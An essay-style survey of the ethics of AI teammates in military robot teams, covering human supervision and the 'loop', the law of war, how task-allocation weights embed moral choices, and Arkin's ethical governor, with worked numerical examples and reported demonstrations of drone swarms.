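# Ethics of AI Teammates in Military Robot Teams: Machine Decisions, Moral Dilemmas and Responsibility

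## AI teammates, human supervision and the rules on force

A military robot team is a group of ground vehicles, aircraft, vessels or software agents that work on a shared task, directed by a few soldiers or sometimes one. The machines can choose their own routes, divide the work among themselves, flag threats and, in some systems, select targets. Ethicists and military lawyers ask which of those decisions a machine may make, and what the soldier in charge must know and be able to stop. They also ask who is responsible when the team wrongly harms someone, since blame can seem due even when no one can fairly be blamed (the "responsibility gap").

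For a long time these questions hardly arose, because a person steered every machine. In the Second World War, German soldiers used remote control to drive the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle packed with explosives. The armed drones that the United States flew after September 2001 were far more capable, but *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) still counts them as tools, because remote operators commanded all their actions, including the release of weapons. But the enemy can jam the radio link, some attacks come too fast for a person to react, and steering a large group of robots would require many operators.

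Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues described control software for US Army and Navy security robots with which one guard could oversee up to 255 unmanned vehicles and sensors. Later, *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) presented a software agent that plans routes for a team of ground robots and passes them to the operator. The US military is now reorganising around such machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a four-star headquarters for its scattered drone efforts to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that the planners were to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

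### Teammates and tools

An AI teammate differs from a tool in having some latitude in how it carries out instructions, and the difference is one of degree. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate this with three naval weapons. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made before launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises a ship's sound signature, so the people who laid it described a target without knowing which vessel would come, or when. An unmanned boat ordered to neutralise any threat has to determine which contacts count as threats. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that experts have to judge whether a machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders, and that no one can define the boundary clearly.

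Research on human-AI teams in general has not drawn a sharper line between a teammate and a tool. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and found that the label covered five quite different sorts of team. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building; in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission together. Two common marks of a team are that its members depend on each other's actions and that they stay together for more than one exchange. But Hughes and Habli point out that the usual definitions do little to help researchers tell a teammate from a tool.

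Another proposal, from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), is that people experience a machine as a teammate only if they see it as pursuing goals and making decisions. This may well be right as psychology, but it is less useful for ethics, because a soldier can feel attached to a machine that makes no decisions, or think of a machine as simple equipment when it makes many.

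A robot or software agent counts as an AI teammate when it takes on part of a team's task and makes some decisions itself, under a human's authority. The word "teammate" does not imply loyalty or a conscience. This caution matters because, as *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes, critics object that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind an AI system or give the machine credit that belongs to people. The paper also credits Klein and colleagues with a practical test of whether people can depend on a machine. People must be able to observe what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

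Prediction may be the hardest of these for a commander. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) warns that robots given a perfectly clear command may carry it out in a way the commander finds counterintuitive, because their reasoning often does not resemble a person's, even when it is adequate for the mission.

### Supervisory control and the loop

Supervisory control means directing machines by setting goals, monitoring them and stepping in, instead of steering them continuously. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea, defined it in 1992 as operators "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs the moment-to-moment control on its own (quoted in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, 2019). *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010)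 lists the five roles Sheridan gave the human supervisor: planning the task before the automation starts, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome to plan better next time. Good planning and instruction reduce the need to monitor and intervene later.

Under "mission command", which most Western armies say they follow, a leader states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as robots gain autonomy, the human role moves from controlling them towards commanding them in this sense. But mission command also rests on trust and shared understanding between people, and for several of its principles, they answer "yes and no" to whether a machine can meet them.

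Writers on military AI usually describe the supervisor's position by reference to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

- A human **in the loop** must approve each action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of certain guided missiles: a person identifies the target and the missile finds its own way there.
- A human **on the loop** can veto an action that the machine would otherwise take. A gun that defends a base might select and shoot at incoming rockets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
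- A human **off the loop** has no part in the action after launch. American documents usually write "out of the loop". The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and destroys them without further instruction.

Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini reproduce a finer scale of ten levels. At level 5 the computer acts once the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that when the operator is distracted, the machine goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

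A machine's place on this scale depends on its buyer's orders, which the buyer can change, rather than on its technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

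Human approval can also cover a group rather than a single target. The Pentagon's category for human-in-the-loop weapons includes those that attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. Suppose a brigade sends drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation has scattered by the time they arrive. According to Just Security's analysis, it is uncertain whether the original approval still allows the drones to find and attack the tanks one by one. By July 2026, a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that contains these categories.

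*Humanwashing* (2026) raises a deeper objection to the vocabulary. It distinguishes a control loop, in which the person's input changes what the machine does, from an information loop, in which the person only learns what is happening. A soldier who watches a live video feed but has no working abort button is only in the information loop. Calling that soldier "on the loop" would suggest a power the soldier doesn't have, so with any system it helps to ask what the operator can change and how quickly.

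### The rules that bind any use of force

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever weapon is used. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain its main principles in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. **Distinction** is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at combatants and military objects. They stress that the rule first permits soldiers to deliberately attack enemy fighters, and then prohibits them from deliberately attacking civilians. Civilians lose that protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, so whether a person may be attacked can depend as much on their conduct as on their clothing.

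**Proportionality** governs civilian harm that the attacker foresees but does not intend. The expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If a mortar crew is firing from beside an occupied house, the crew is a lawful target, so attacking it satisfies distinction. Whether the attack may go ahead still depends on how many people in the house it would probably kill and how much silencing the mortar matters. No formula converts one of these into the other. Because the rule concerns expected rather than actual results, an attacker can break it even if the attack happens to kill nobody.

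**Necessity** allows only the force that a military purpose requires. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that it protects even enemy combatants from needless harm. They add a principle of humanity, which rules out certain means altogether, such as biological weapons.

The duty to take **precautions** sets out what people must do to follow these principles. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. If an attack may affect civilians, they must give effective advance warning unless circumstances prevent it. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States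 has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Soldiers mostly encounter all this as **rules of engagement**, the orders that say when and how a force may use weapons. These can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. The law might allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter on sight, while the rules of engagement for a checkpoint allow fire only at someone who shows hostile intent and has ignored a warning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the American directive on such weapons, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The 2016 survey of small robot teams describes one advantage of robots as the speed with which a commander can send them changed rules, compared with soldiers in the field. Transmission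 is faster, but a robot may still be unable to recognise "hostile intent" when a new rule requires it.

### Moral dilemmas

In a moral dilemma, every available action violates at least one moral norm. Van Diggelen and colleagues use an example from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. Families, captives or people sheltering from the war may be inside, or the building may be empty. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw and leave it to the enemy.

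Whether this is a dilemma in the strict sense depends on the last two options. Entering the building violates a norm only if the danger exceeds what a commander may ask of soldiers, and withdrawing violates one only if it abandons people the soldiers had a duty to protect. If either option requires a great sacrifice but violates no norm, the soldiers face a hard but permitted choice. They may regret the sacrifice, but they wrong no one by choosing that option.

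A technical error is different from a moral dilemma. Suppose a camera system labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle and a soldier fires because of the label. No norms were in conflict, and with the correct label the soldier would have known what to do. Better sensors and testing reduce such errors but help less with dilemmas. In the apartment case, a perfect sensor would resolve the dilemma if it showed that the building was empty. If it showed three families inside, the soldiers would have the same options but understand the consequences of each more clearly.

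Moral decisions include much more than dilemmas. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety, privacy or freedom, directly or through later decisions. Under this definition, choosing to do nothing or handing the choice to someone else can be a moral decision.

### A patrol with four robots

In a hypothetical mission, an operator sits in a military vehicle at the edge of a town while four ground robots scout the streets ahead. All four have cameras and a loudspeaker, and one also has a gun. A planning agent assigns their tasks and proposes their routes, much like the RoboLeader software of Chen and colleagues. If a street is blocked or hostile, the agent finds which planned routes cross it, computes a tight detour that rejoins the old route, and sends it to the operator to approve or modify. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation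 on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny simulated a very similar job, with one operator, four ground robots and an agent that changes their plans as the mission develops.

The operator's second duty is local security, the measures a unit takes close to its position to detect attackers and prevent surprise. Here that means watching the vehicle's surroundings. While the operator is checking a detour, a person carrying a bundle walks towards the vehicle from a side street. The person may be a civilian.

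| Decision | In the patrol | Is it a moral decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The agent sends a robot around a blocked street | Usually not, but it becomes one if the detour takes the armed robot past a school or draws fire towards homes |
| Task | The agent picks one robot to inspect a doorway and another to cover the vehicle's rear | Partly: battery life is a technical matter, while an uncovered rear endangers the crew |
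| Alert | The software flags the walker to the operator, or stays silent | Yes: a missed alert can cost the crew their lives, and a false one can make a civilian look hostile |
| Warning | The operator or a robot tells the person to stop | Yes: it may frighten or confuse a civilian, but it also gives that person a chance to show what they intend |
| Force | The gun fires or holds fire | Always, since lives depend on it either way |

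The upper rows are the troublesome ones. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that humans must make all the moral decisions in a team, as part of what they call meaningful human control (roughly, control that lets people direct a system for their own moral reasons and answer for what it does). Machines may still handle matters without moral weight, such as locomotion. On this patrol, though, locomotion sometimes has moral weight. If the operator must review every route in case it does, supervision comes close to steering again. If nobody reviews the routes, the agent will make a few moral decisions without anyone noticing that they were moral.

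The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it leaves out the three scouts without guns, even though an alert from one of them might lead a soldier to shoot. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from the senior-level review that autonomous weapons otherwise need. A weapon qualifies if it protects a crewed vehicle by selecting and stopping incoming munitions under an operator's supervision. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning objects, so it would not cover a gun that itself selected the person in the side street as a target.

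When the person is two hundred metres away, the operator faces no dilemma, because the operator can give a warning without wronging anyone. If the person does not respond and keeps walking until they are close to the vehicle, firing may kill a civilian and holding fire may get the crew killed. An operator who has spent the past minute dealing with another robot's detour has less time to find out whether the person is a threat.

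## How a robot team divides its tasks and where moral choices enter

On the patrol, the planning agent sends one robot to a doorway and another to cover the vehicle's rear. Delivery firms use nearly the same mathematics to match drivers to parcels. But on a patrol, some of the numbers in the calculation represent danger to people, and someone has to choose them, usually long before the patrol sets out.

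### From a goal to a plan

Coordination usually takes five steps. A person sets a goal and some limits. Software then breaks the goal into tasks, estimates what each task would require of each robot, assigns the tasks, and revises the plan as events occur.

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for a simulated city fire, where robots have to find people and escort them to a safe zone. The user describes the mission in ordinary language, including its rules and competing priorities. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, turns the description into subtasks, such as inspecting a block or escorting a group, and marks which must come first. It also selects which drones to hand over to a separate search program that runs without further instruction. Ordinary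 code then checks the LLM's list and sends it back if it includes a street that isn't on the map or an action no robot can perform.

A conventional optimiser, not the LLM, decides which ground robot does which subtask. For every pairing of robot and subtask, the software calculates how long the robot would need to get there and finish, and enters an infinite time if the robot can't do the subtask at all. The optimiser then picks the combination that takes the least time. The system calls the LLM again when a robot fails, when all the robots have finished, or when the map changes in a way the user has declared relevant. At each call, the optimiser may move a task to a robot that would finish it sooner, and a small penalty keeps tasks from switching back and forth between robots for trivial gains.

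Older systems relied on hand-written rules for much of the work of dividing tasks. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites one LLM planner that succeeded 71% of the time, against 14% for rule-based allocation. Feedback from the robots also matters. Another planner in the survey succeeded in 97.5% of simulated tasks, but only 75% when researchers removed its record of what the robots had done so far.

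### The assignment problem

Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost if robot $i$ does task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The planner looks for the assignment that solves

$$\min_{x} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every task } j, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every robot } i.$$

In words, every task gets exactly one robot, no robot gets more than one task, and the total cost is as low as possible. (With more tasks than robots, some tasks have to wait for the next round.)

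Suppose robot 1 needs 2 minutes to reach the doorway and 3 to reach the vehicle's rear, while robot 2 needs 4 and 9. If robot 1 takes the doorway, its quickest job, robot 2 has to cover the rear, and their combined travel time is 11 minutes. Swapping the two jobs reduces it to 7.

A central planner finds the second answer because it compares whole combinations, but it needs current information about every robot, which the radio link may not be able to carry on a battlefield. An auction needs less information. The software announces a task, each robot calculates the effort the task would take and bids that figure, and the lowest bid wins. But when tasks are auctioned one at a time, the result depends on their order. If the doorway comes first, robot 1 wins it and nobody covers the rear for 9 minutes, whereas robot 1 would reach the rear in 3 minutes if that task came first. Whoever set the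 order has therefore decided how long the crew is exposed from behind, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about the crew.

Some LLM-based teams negotiate instead. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), each robot's language model proposes a division of labour and writes a campaign speech to become the team's leader. The instructions tell the robots to work in parallel for efficiency and to use each robot's special abilities.

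In a swarm, no one assigns tasks to the robots. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, modelled robots that each react to only a few others, much as birds in a flock do. A robot may copy its neighbours, keep away from them, or switch behaviour when a signal crosses a threshold, and together these reactions produce the group's pattern. A person steers the group by controlling a few leader robots that the rest follow.

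### The weight on civilian exposure

In Mendoza and colleagues' assignment formula, cost means time and nothing else. That is reasonable for a rescue, where delay is most of the danger. On the patrol, a robot that drives down a residential street may also draw fire towards the people who live there, so a planner might use

$$\text{cost} = \text{time} + w \times \text{exposure},$$

where exposure is a score from 0 to 1 for the danger that the robot's passage brings to civilians, and the weight $w$ converts that danger into minutes.

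A robot can reach the same corner by two routes. Route 1 takes 6 minutes with an exposure of 0.4, and route 2 takes 10 minutes with an exposure of 0.1. If $w$ is the weight on exposure, the routes score $6 + 0.4w$ and $10 + 0.1w$, and the robot takes the one with the lower score. The scores are equal when $0.3w = 4$, or $w \approx 13.3$. With a weight of 10, the scores are 10 and 11, so the robot takes the shorter route past the houses. With a weight of 20, they are 14 and 12, so it takes the longer route around them.

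With a weight of 13, the planner treats the worst possible exposure, a score of 1, as no worse than a 13-minute delay. A commander might well refuse that trade if it were put in plain words. The right weight also depends on the mission, because four minutes matter much more when a wounded soldier is waiting at the corner than when the robot is only going to look at a doorway.

The exposure score can be wrong even if everyone agrees on the weight. With $w = 15$, the planner chooses route 2, which has a cost of 11.5, over route 1, which has a cost of 12. If an old map puts the exposure on route 1 at 0.3, the cost of route 1 falls to 10.5 and the robot drives past the houses, which leaves the civilians in the same position as if someone had changed the team's values.

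Real planners use this form. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026) routes a ground vehicle using the sum of its travel time and its own exposure to threats, with the exposure multiplied by a conversion factor. It replans when a drone detects a new threat zone. The formula leaves out danger to bystanders, which has the same effect on the route as giving that danger a weight of zero. Civilian drone research has had a similar gap. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) found that path planners rarely included risk in the quantity they optimised, and proposed a model that takes population density into account.

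An engineer might set the weight by adjusting it until the test routes look sensible, or an official might set it when writing the specification. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025), a Portuguese route-planning framework for military ground vehicles, instead takes "mission priorities defined by the commander" as one of its inputs. This seems better, since a commander has the authority to accept risk on behalf of others and can be held to account for it, but it only works if the commander understands how the setting affects actual routes.

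The operator may never see the weight. A proposed detour appears as a line on a map with a button to accept it, and in the example the line would be the same for a weight of 5 or 13. It would be more useful to show the rejected route as well, with a note that it takes four minutes longer and cuts the exposure from 0.4 to 0.1. An operator can judge that trade-off without knowing any formula, whereas seeing the weight wouldn't help much. However, reading such notes for four robots takes attention away from the side street.

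Another moral choice is whether to trade civilian danger against other goals at all. In a weighted sum, a large enough saving in time can outweigh any amount of exposure. If the commander instead sets a fixed limit and rules out every route with an exposure above 0.3, route 1 is unavailable however much time it saves. Software that blocks forbidden actions applies limits of this kind. A sensible planner would probably use both a limit and a weighted sum, since a limit alone does not favor an exposure of 0.1 over one of 0.29.

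### Priorities in words and thresholds for alerts

With LLM planners, the weight may not exist as a number. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) instructs its model to use "judgment and reasoning, not formulas" and to make tasks succeed while keeping the workload fair between robots. A commander can read and correct an instruction like this more easily than a line of code, and could add that civilian safety comes before speed. But the instruction doesn't show how much delay the model will accept for a given gain in safety. One way to find out would be to give the planner many pairs of routes like the two above and see at what point its choice changes.

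Alerts contain a similar trade. Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that the person walking towards the vehicle is an attacker. If a missed attacker counts as a loss of $M$ and a false alarm as a loss of $F$, it should alert the operator when $pM > (1-p)F$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

If a missed attacker is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 5%. An engineer who leaves it at 50% has treated the two errors as equally bad. They may have been thinking only about classifier accuracy, but the setting still determines how often the crew is not warned of an attacker and how often a soldier looks at a farmer through a gunsight.

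Thresholds also affect where the robots look next. In Mendoza and colleagues' fire simulation, a drone that flies over a block and misses the people there reports the block as clear. The search program then gives the block a lower value and sends drones back less often. Mendoza and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving the LLM the time since the team last observed each area. In one run without that information, the drones covered the map once and moved on to other work, and the team never found the last group of people.

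### Dilemmas that arise in groups

Choosing which robot to risk is a moral choice because of what each robot is doing for people. The loss of the robot itself wrongs nobody, since it is equipment. For example, one of a vehicle crew's two robots may have to go down a street that might be mined. The older robot is worth less money, but it is watching the vehicle's rear. A planner that considers only the robots' prices will send the older one and leave the crew unprotected from behind.

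The objective function that a planner minimises can determine whom a robot team leaves unguarded. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) lists several common ones, including the total cost and the highest cost to any one robot. Suppose two robots guard a base with two gates. Under the first plan, a robot can reach the north gate in 2 minutes and the south gate in 12. Under the second, a robot can reach either gate in 8 minutes. Minimising the total time selects the first plan (14 minutes against 16), while minimising the longest time selects the second (8 minutes against 12). Neither objective is neutral, and people near the south gate would have good reason to ask which one the designers used.

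Some apparent dilemmas of this sort result from bad planning. Mendoza and colleagues compared their system with a reconstruction of CoMuRoS, an earlier LLM planner. The reconstruction often sent its fast drones to escort people the team had already found, which stopped the search for others. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described more exploration as unnecessary because the team had seen every area once. The reconstruction brought 32.5% of people to safety, against 98.1% for the new system. These figures are weak evidence about CoMuRoS itself, because they come from a small set of simulated runs and the reconstruction lacked some of the original's features. A tired human team might make the same mistake, since the people in view are the ones who seem to need help. With a better division of labour, the robot team could do nearly all of the escorting and searching, so it did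 not really have to choose between them.

Diverting a robot to an injured civilian is a harder case, because the robot has to leave another task. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) simulated a comparable diversion in *Should we get involved?*, though their robots were decommissioning a nuclear site and nobody was hurt. Teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots mapped rooms, located radiation and moved barrels, and either a central planner or an auction assigned the work. In the "collaboration" condition, the operator took over one robot and steered it through its existing task. In the "intervention" condition, the operator took a robot away for an unrelated purpose, its task failed, and the software had to find another robot to do that task. They ran each combination 40 times.

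Without human involvement, completion times averaged about 248 seconds. Collaboration cut this by about 21 seconds, and intervention added about 43. Central planning and auctions did not differ overall. The direction of both human effects followed largely from the simulation's assumptions that a human at the controls cuts a task's difficulty to a third and that a diverted robot always fails its original task. So the figures don't show how much real operators help or hinder.

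Intervention had less effect on larger teams. With four robots and a central planner, it reduced the number of completed requests from 5.85 to 3.85, out of a possible 7. With eight robots, the number fell only from 6.45 to 6.35, because another robot could usually take over. If that carries over to a patrol, whoever decides how many robots to send also partly decides whether helping a casualty will be a dilemma or a minor delay.

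Bolarinwa and colleagues advise designers to avoid human intervention if they can. This advice is wrong, or at least incomplete, in the case of the injured civilian. Their measure counts the task that the robot abandoned but gives no credit for the task the operator diverted it to. A planner with the same objective would treat a rescue as a malfunction. In a system like Mendoza and colleagues', where the user lists in advance which objects should trigger a new plan, a robot could drive past a wounded person without replanning if nobody had listed wounded people.

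A group can also cause harm that no single robot's decision produced. For example, four robots in a market square with four exits might each be programmed to stop at the nearest exit that no other robot occupies. If all four move at once, they block every exit, and the crowd is trapped when shooting starts. Software that checked each robot's action separately would have approved all four, because each move alone would have left three exits open.

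The obvious remedy is a limit on the team as a whole, such as always leaving two exits clear. But some part of the system then has to track every robot's position, and a swarm that runs on local rules may have no such part. Copying makes this worse. Goodrich and colleagues describe how, in animal groups, one individual's behaviour can spread until most of the group is doing it. In a robot swarm with the same rule, one machine's false alarm could lead the others to converge on the same bystander. The operator may not be able to undo this with one command, because in their model the human directly influences only the leaders. In their simulations, that influence changed the group's structure or risked splitting it, depending on how the other robots responded to leaders.

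### What the human decides in current systems

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a competition for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends.

The American company Scout AI (2026) has demonstrated an LLM-based planner of this type called Fury. According to the company, a commander gives Fury an objective, and Fury writes a plan and submits it for approval. It then instructs a ground vehicle and several drones in ordinary language. In the demonstration, once a drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the other machines and arranged the follow-on actions itself while a human supervised. As with the scattered tank formation, the commander's approval of the first plan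 may not cover the revised one.

Ukrainian units already use coordinated drones in combat, with software from the company Swarmer. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which summarises a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission with three drones, though some have used eight. A reconnaissance drone plans the route to the target, and the bombers decide together when to strike and which of them will do it. Swarmer says a human has to authorise any attack.

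Fink and Westlake, who help develop such systems, give a similar account of a Ukrainian command centre in *NATO Drones* (2026). The software helps to pick a drone by its location, payload and chances of survival, and the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They say Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, though not all of these were necessarily coordinated attacks.

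None of Fink and Westlake's three criteria concerns civilians near the target, so protecting them depends on the operator's confirmation. That protection can fail if the drones choose the moment of attack after the operator has looked at the target, because someone may walk into the area before the strike, and the operator can stop it only if the link still works.

The operator has a narrower but more exact choice in a demonstration that Bloomberg's Katrina Manson watched on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the August report, describes five small Auterion quadcopters attacking a working Cold War tank. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's video, marked five points on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own patch of the image, and hit the side of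 the tank with chalk charges instead of explosives. One person had chosen the target and all five points of impact, and the drones controlled only the flight, though they would have followed the tank if it had moved.

Auterion had already held a live test in Florida in January 2026 in which one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to defence-industry.eu's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, which draws on the company's announcement. In Ukraine its drones attack autonomously but one at a time. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently always checks each target the AI finds before allowing a strike, but that the technology could already carry out the whole sequence without one. The defence publication Janes reports a similar plan to have AI control a British swarm in operations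 while humans decide on lethal force. That swarm flew a test with eight vehicles in April 2026.

A Pentagon trial in June 2026 shows why the human check matters. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. The official described the commanders as "over the loop", somewhere between in and out of it, but if the drones cannot attack until a person confirms the target, that person is in the loop in the usual sense.

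The commanders had a chance to reject the pickups because the drones submitted them for approval as targets. If a drone fails to flag an armed vehicle, or a planner leaves a gate uncovered, neither error produces a request for approval, so the confirmation step gives a person no similar chance to correct it.

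## How moral rules are programmed into robots

In the Pentagon's June trial, human commanders stopped the drones from attacking the white pickups. Engineers have also tried to build such a check into the robot. The best-known design is the ethical governor, a software layer that checks a robot's proposed action against coded rules and can block it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated armed drone in 2009, and later designs have used its name or test cases.

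### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin took the word from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. His version sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the weapon, and it runs only when that software proposes lethal force. It then goes through five steps:

1. The perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a certainty. If the certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor records "target discriminated" as true. It records other facts in the same form, such as "target within kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks).
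2. It checks the prohibitions. Each is a logical formula, such as "target discriminated and target near a cultural landmark". If any of them is true, the robot may not fire.
3. It checks the obligations, which come from the mission's rules of engagement. At least one, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", has to be true, or the robot doesn't fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings from each weapon and release position, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
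5. It lets the attack go ahead, perhaps with a different weapon or position, or blocks it and reports which rule was responsible.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that legal permission to kill is not enough for a robot, and that its orders must also require the attack. This makes the design stricter than the law, but the robot lacks a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy whom the law allows them to shoot. Once its orders oblige it to fire and no prohibition applies, only the limit on collateral damage or the operator can hold it back.

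That limit comes from a table based on the target's military necessity, which someone rates from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If every position for one weapon would do too much harm, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team ran the prototype through two simulated cases. In the first, based on a real decision by the US military in 2006, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the table were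 invented for the demonstration, so the result isn't evidence about real bombs. But it does show that whoever sets the necessity level is deciding how much danger the people in the taxi may be put in, much as whoever sets a route planner's weight on exposure is deciding this for the people in the houses.

A single operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor has permitted, without giving a reason. Overriding the governor to fire takes two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, each with a separate code. The screen lists every rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to tick off each one. The software then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the reports would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks, but he did not know whether the Pentagon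 intended to use the design.

The formula combines the governor's output with the operator's override using an "exclusive or". This is a flaw because the override reverses the governor's output, whatever it is. Suppose the operator presses stop while the governor permits firing, and a second later the governor detects a cemetery and no longer permits it. If the stop signal is still on, the formula turns "do not fire" into "fire", unless the two-person check prevents this. Separate commands for stopping and firing would avoid the problem.

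### Weighing force protection against proportionality

An operator can review one attack, but not the thousands in a computer simulation of an operation. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that people design the moral measures before the simulation and choose from a few options after it. During the simulation, the software has to combine the measures by itself, so it needs a weight for each one.

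They derive the weights from how much each measure varies. For each option $m$ and each moral attribute $r$, the simulation records scores in many situations and calculates their mean and their variance $V(m,r)$. It then works out each option's share of the attribute's total variance, and the entropy of those shares:

$$p(m,r) = \frac{V(m,r)}{\sum_i V(i,r)}, \qquad E(r) = -\sum_m p(m,r)\,\log p(m,r).$$

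Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. An attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the total for all attributes.

Akay and colleagues used a synthetic case in which an armoured enemy formation approaches a patrol that has an autonomous weapon. The attribute "force protection" represents the military advantage of firing, and a higher "proportionality" score means the weapon is more likely to have permission to fire. They compared two scenarios, the second more ethically complex, to see which suited the weapon better, and drew 300 samples for each combination of scenario and attribute.

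| | Force protection, mean (variance) | Proportionality, mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The variance shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. Their entropies are 0.58 and 0.50, which give weights of 0.54 and 0.46. Scenario 1 then scores $0.54 \times 15 + 0.46 \times 4 = 9.94$ and scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the method favours using the weapon in scenario 1.

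Another version uses an expert's advance estimates of the variance shares as a human prior. Each attribute's weight depends on how far the simulated shares $p$ diverge from the expert's shares $q$, measured by $\sum_m p \log (p/q)$. The expert's estimates for force protection (0.7 and 0.3) were close to the simulated shares, but those for proportionality (0.1 and 0.9) were further off. The weights became 0.07 for force protection and 0.93 for proportionality, which reversed the ranking and put scenario 2 ahead by 9.86 to 4.77. A further version, which compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others, gave weights of 0.50 each and put scenario 1 ahead again, by 9.5 to 9.0.

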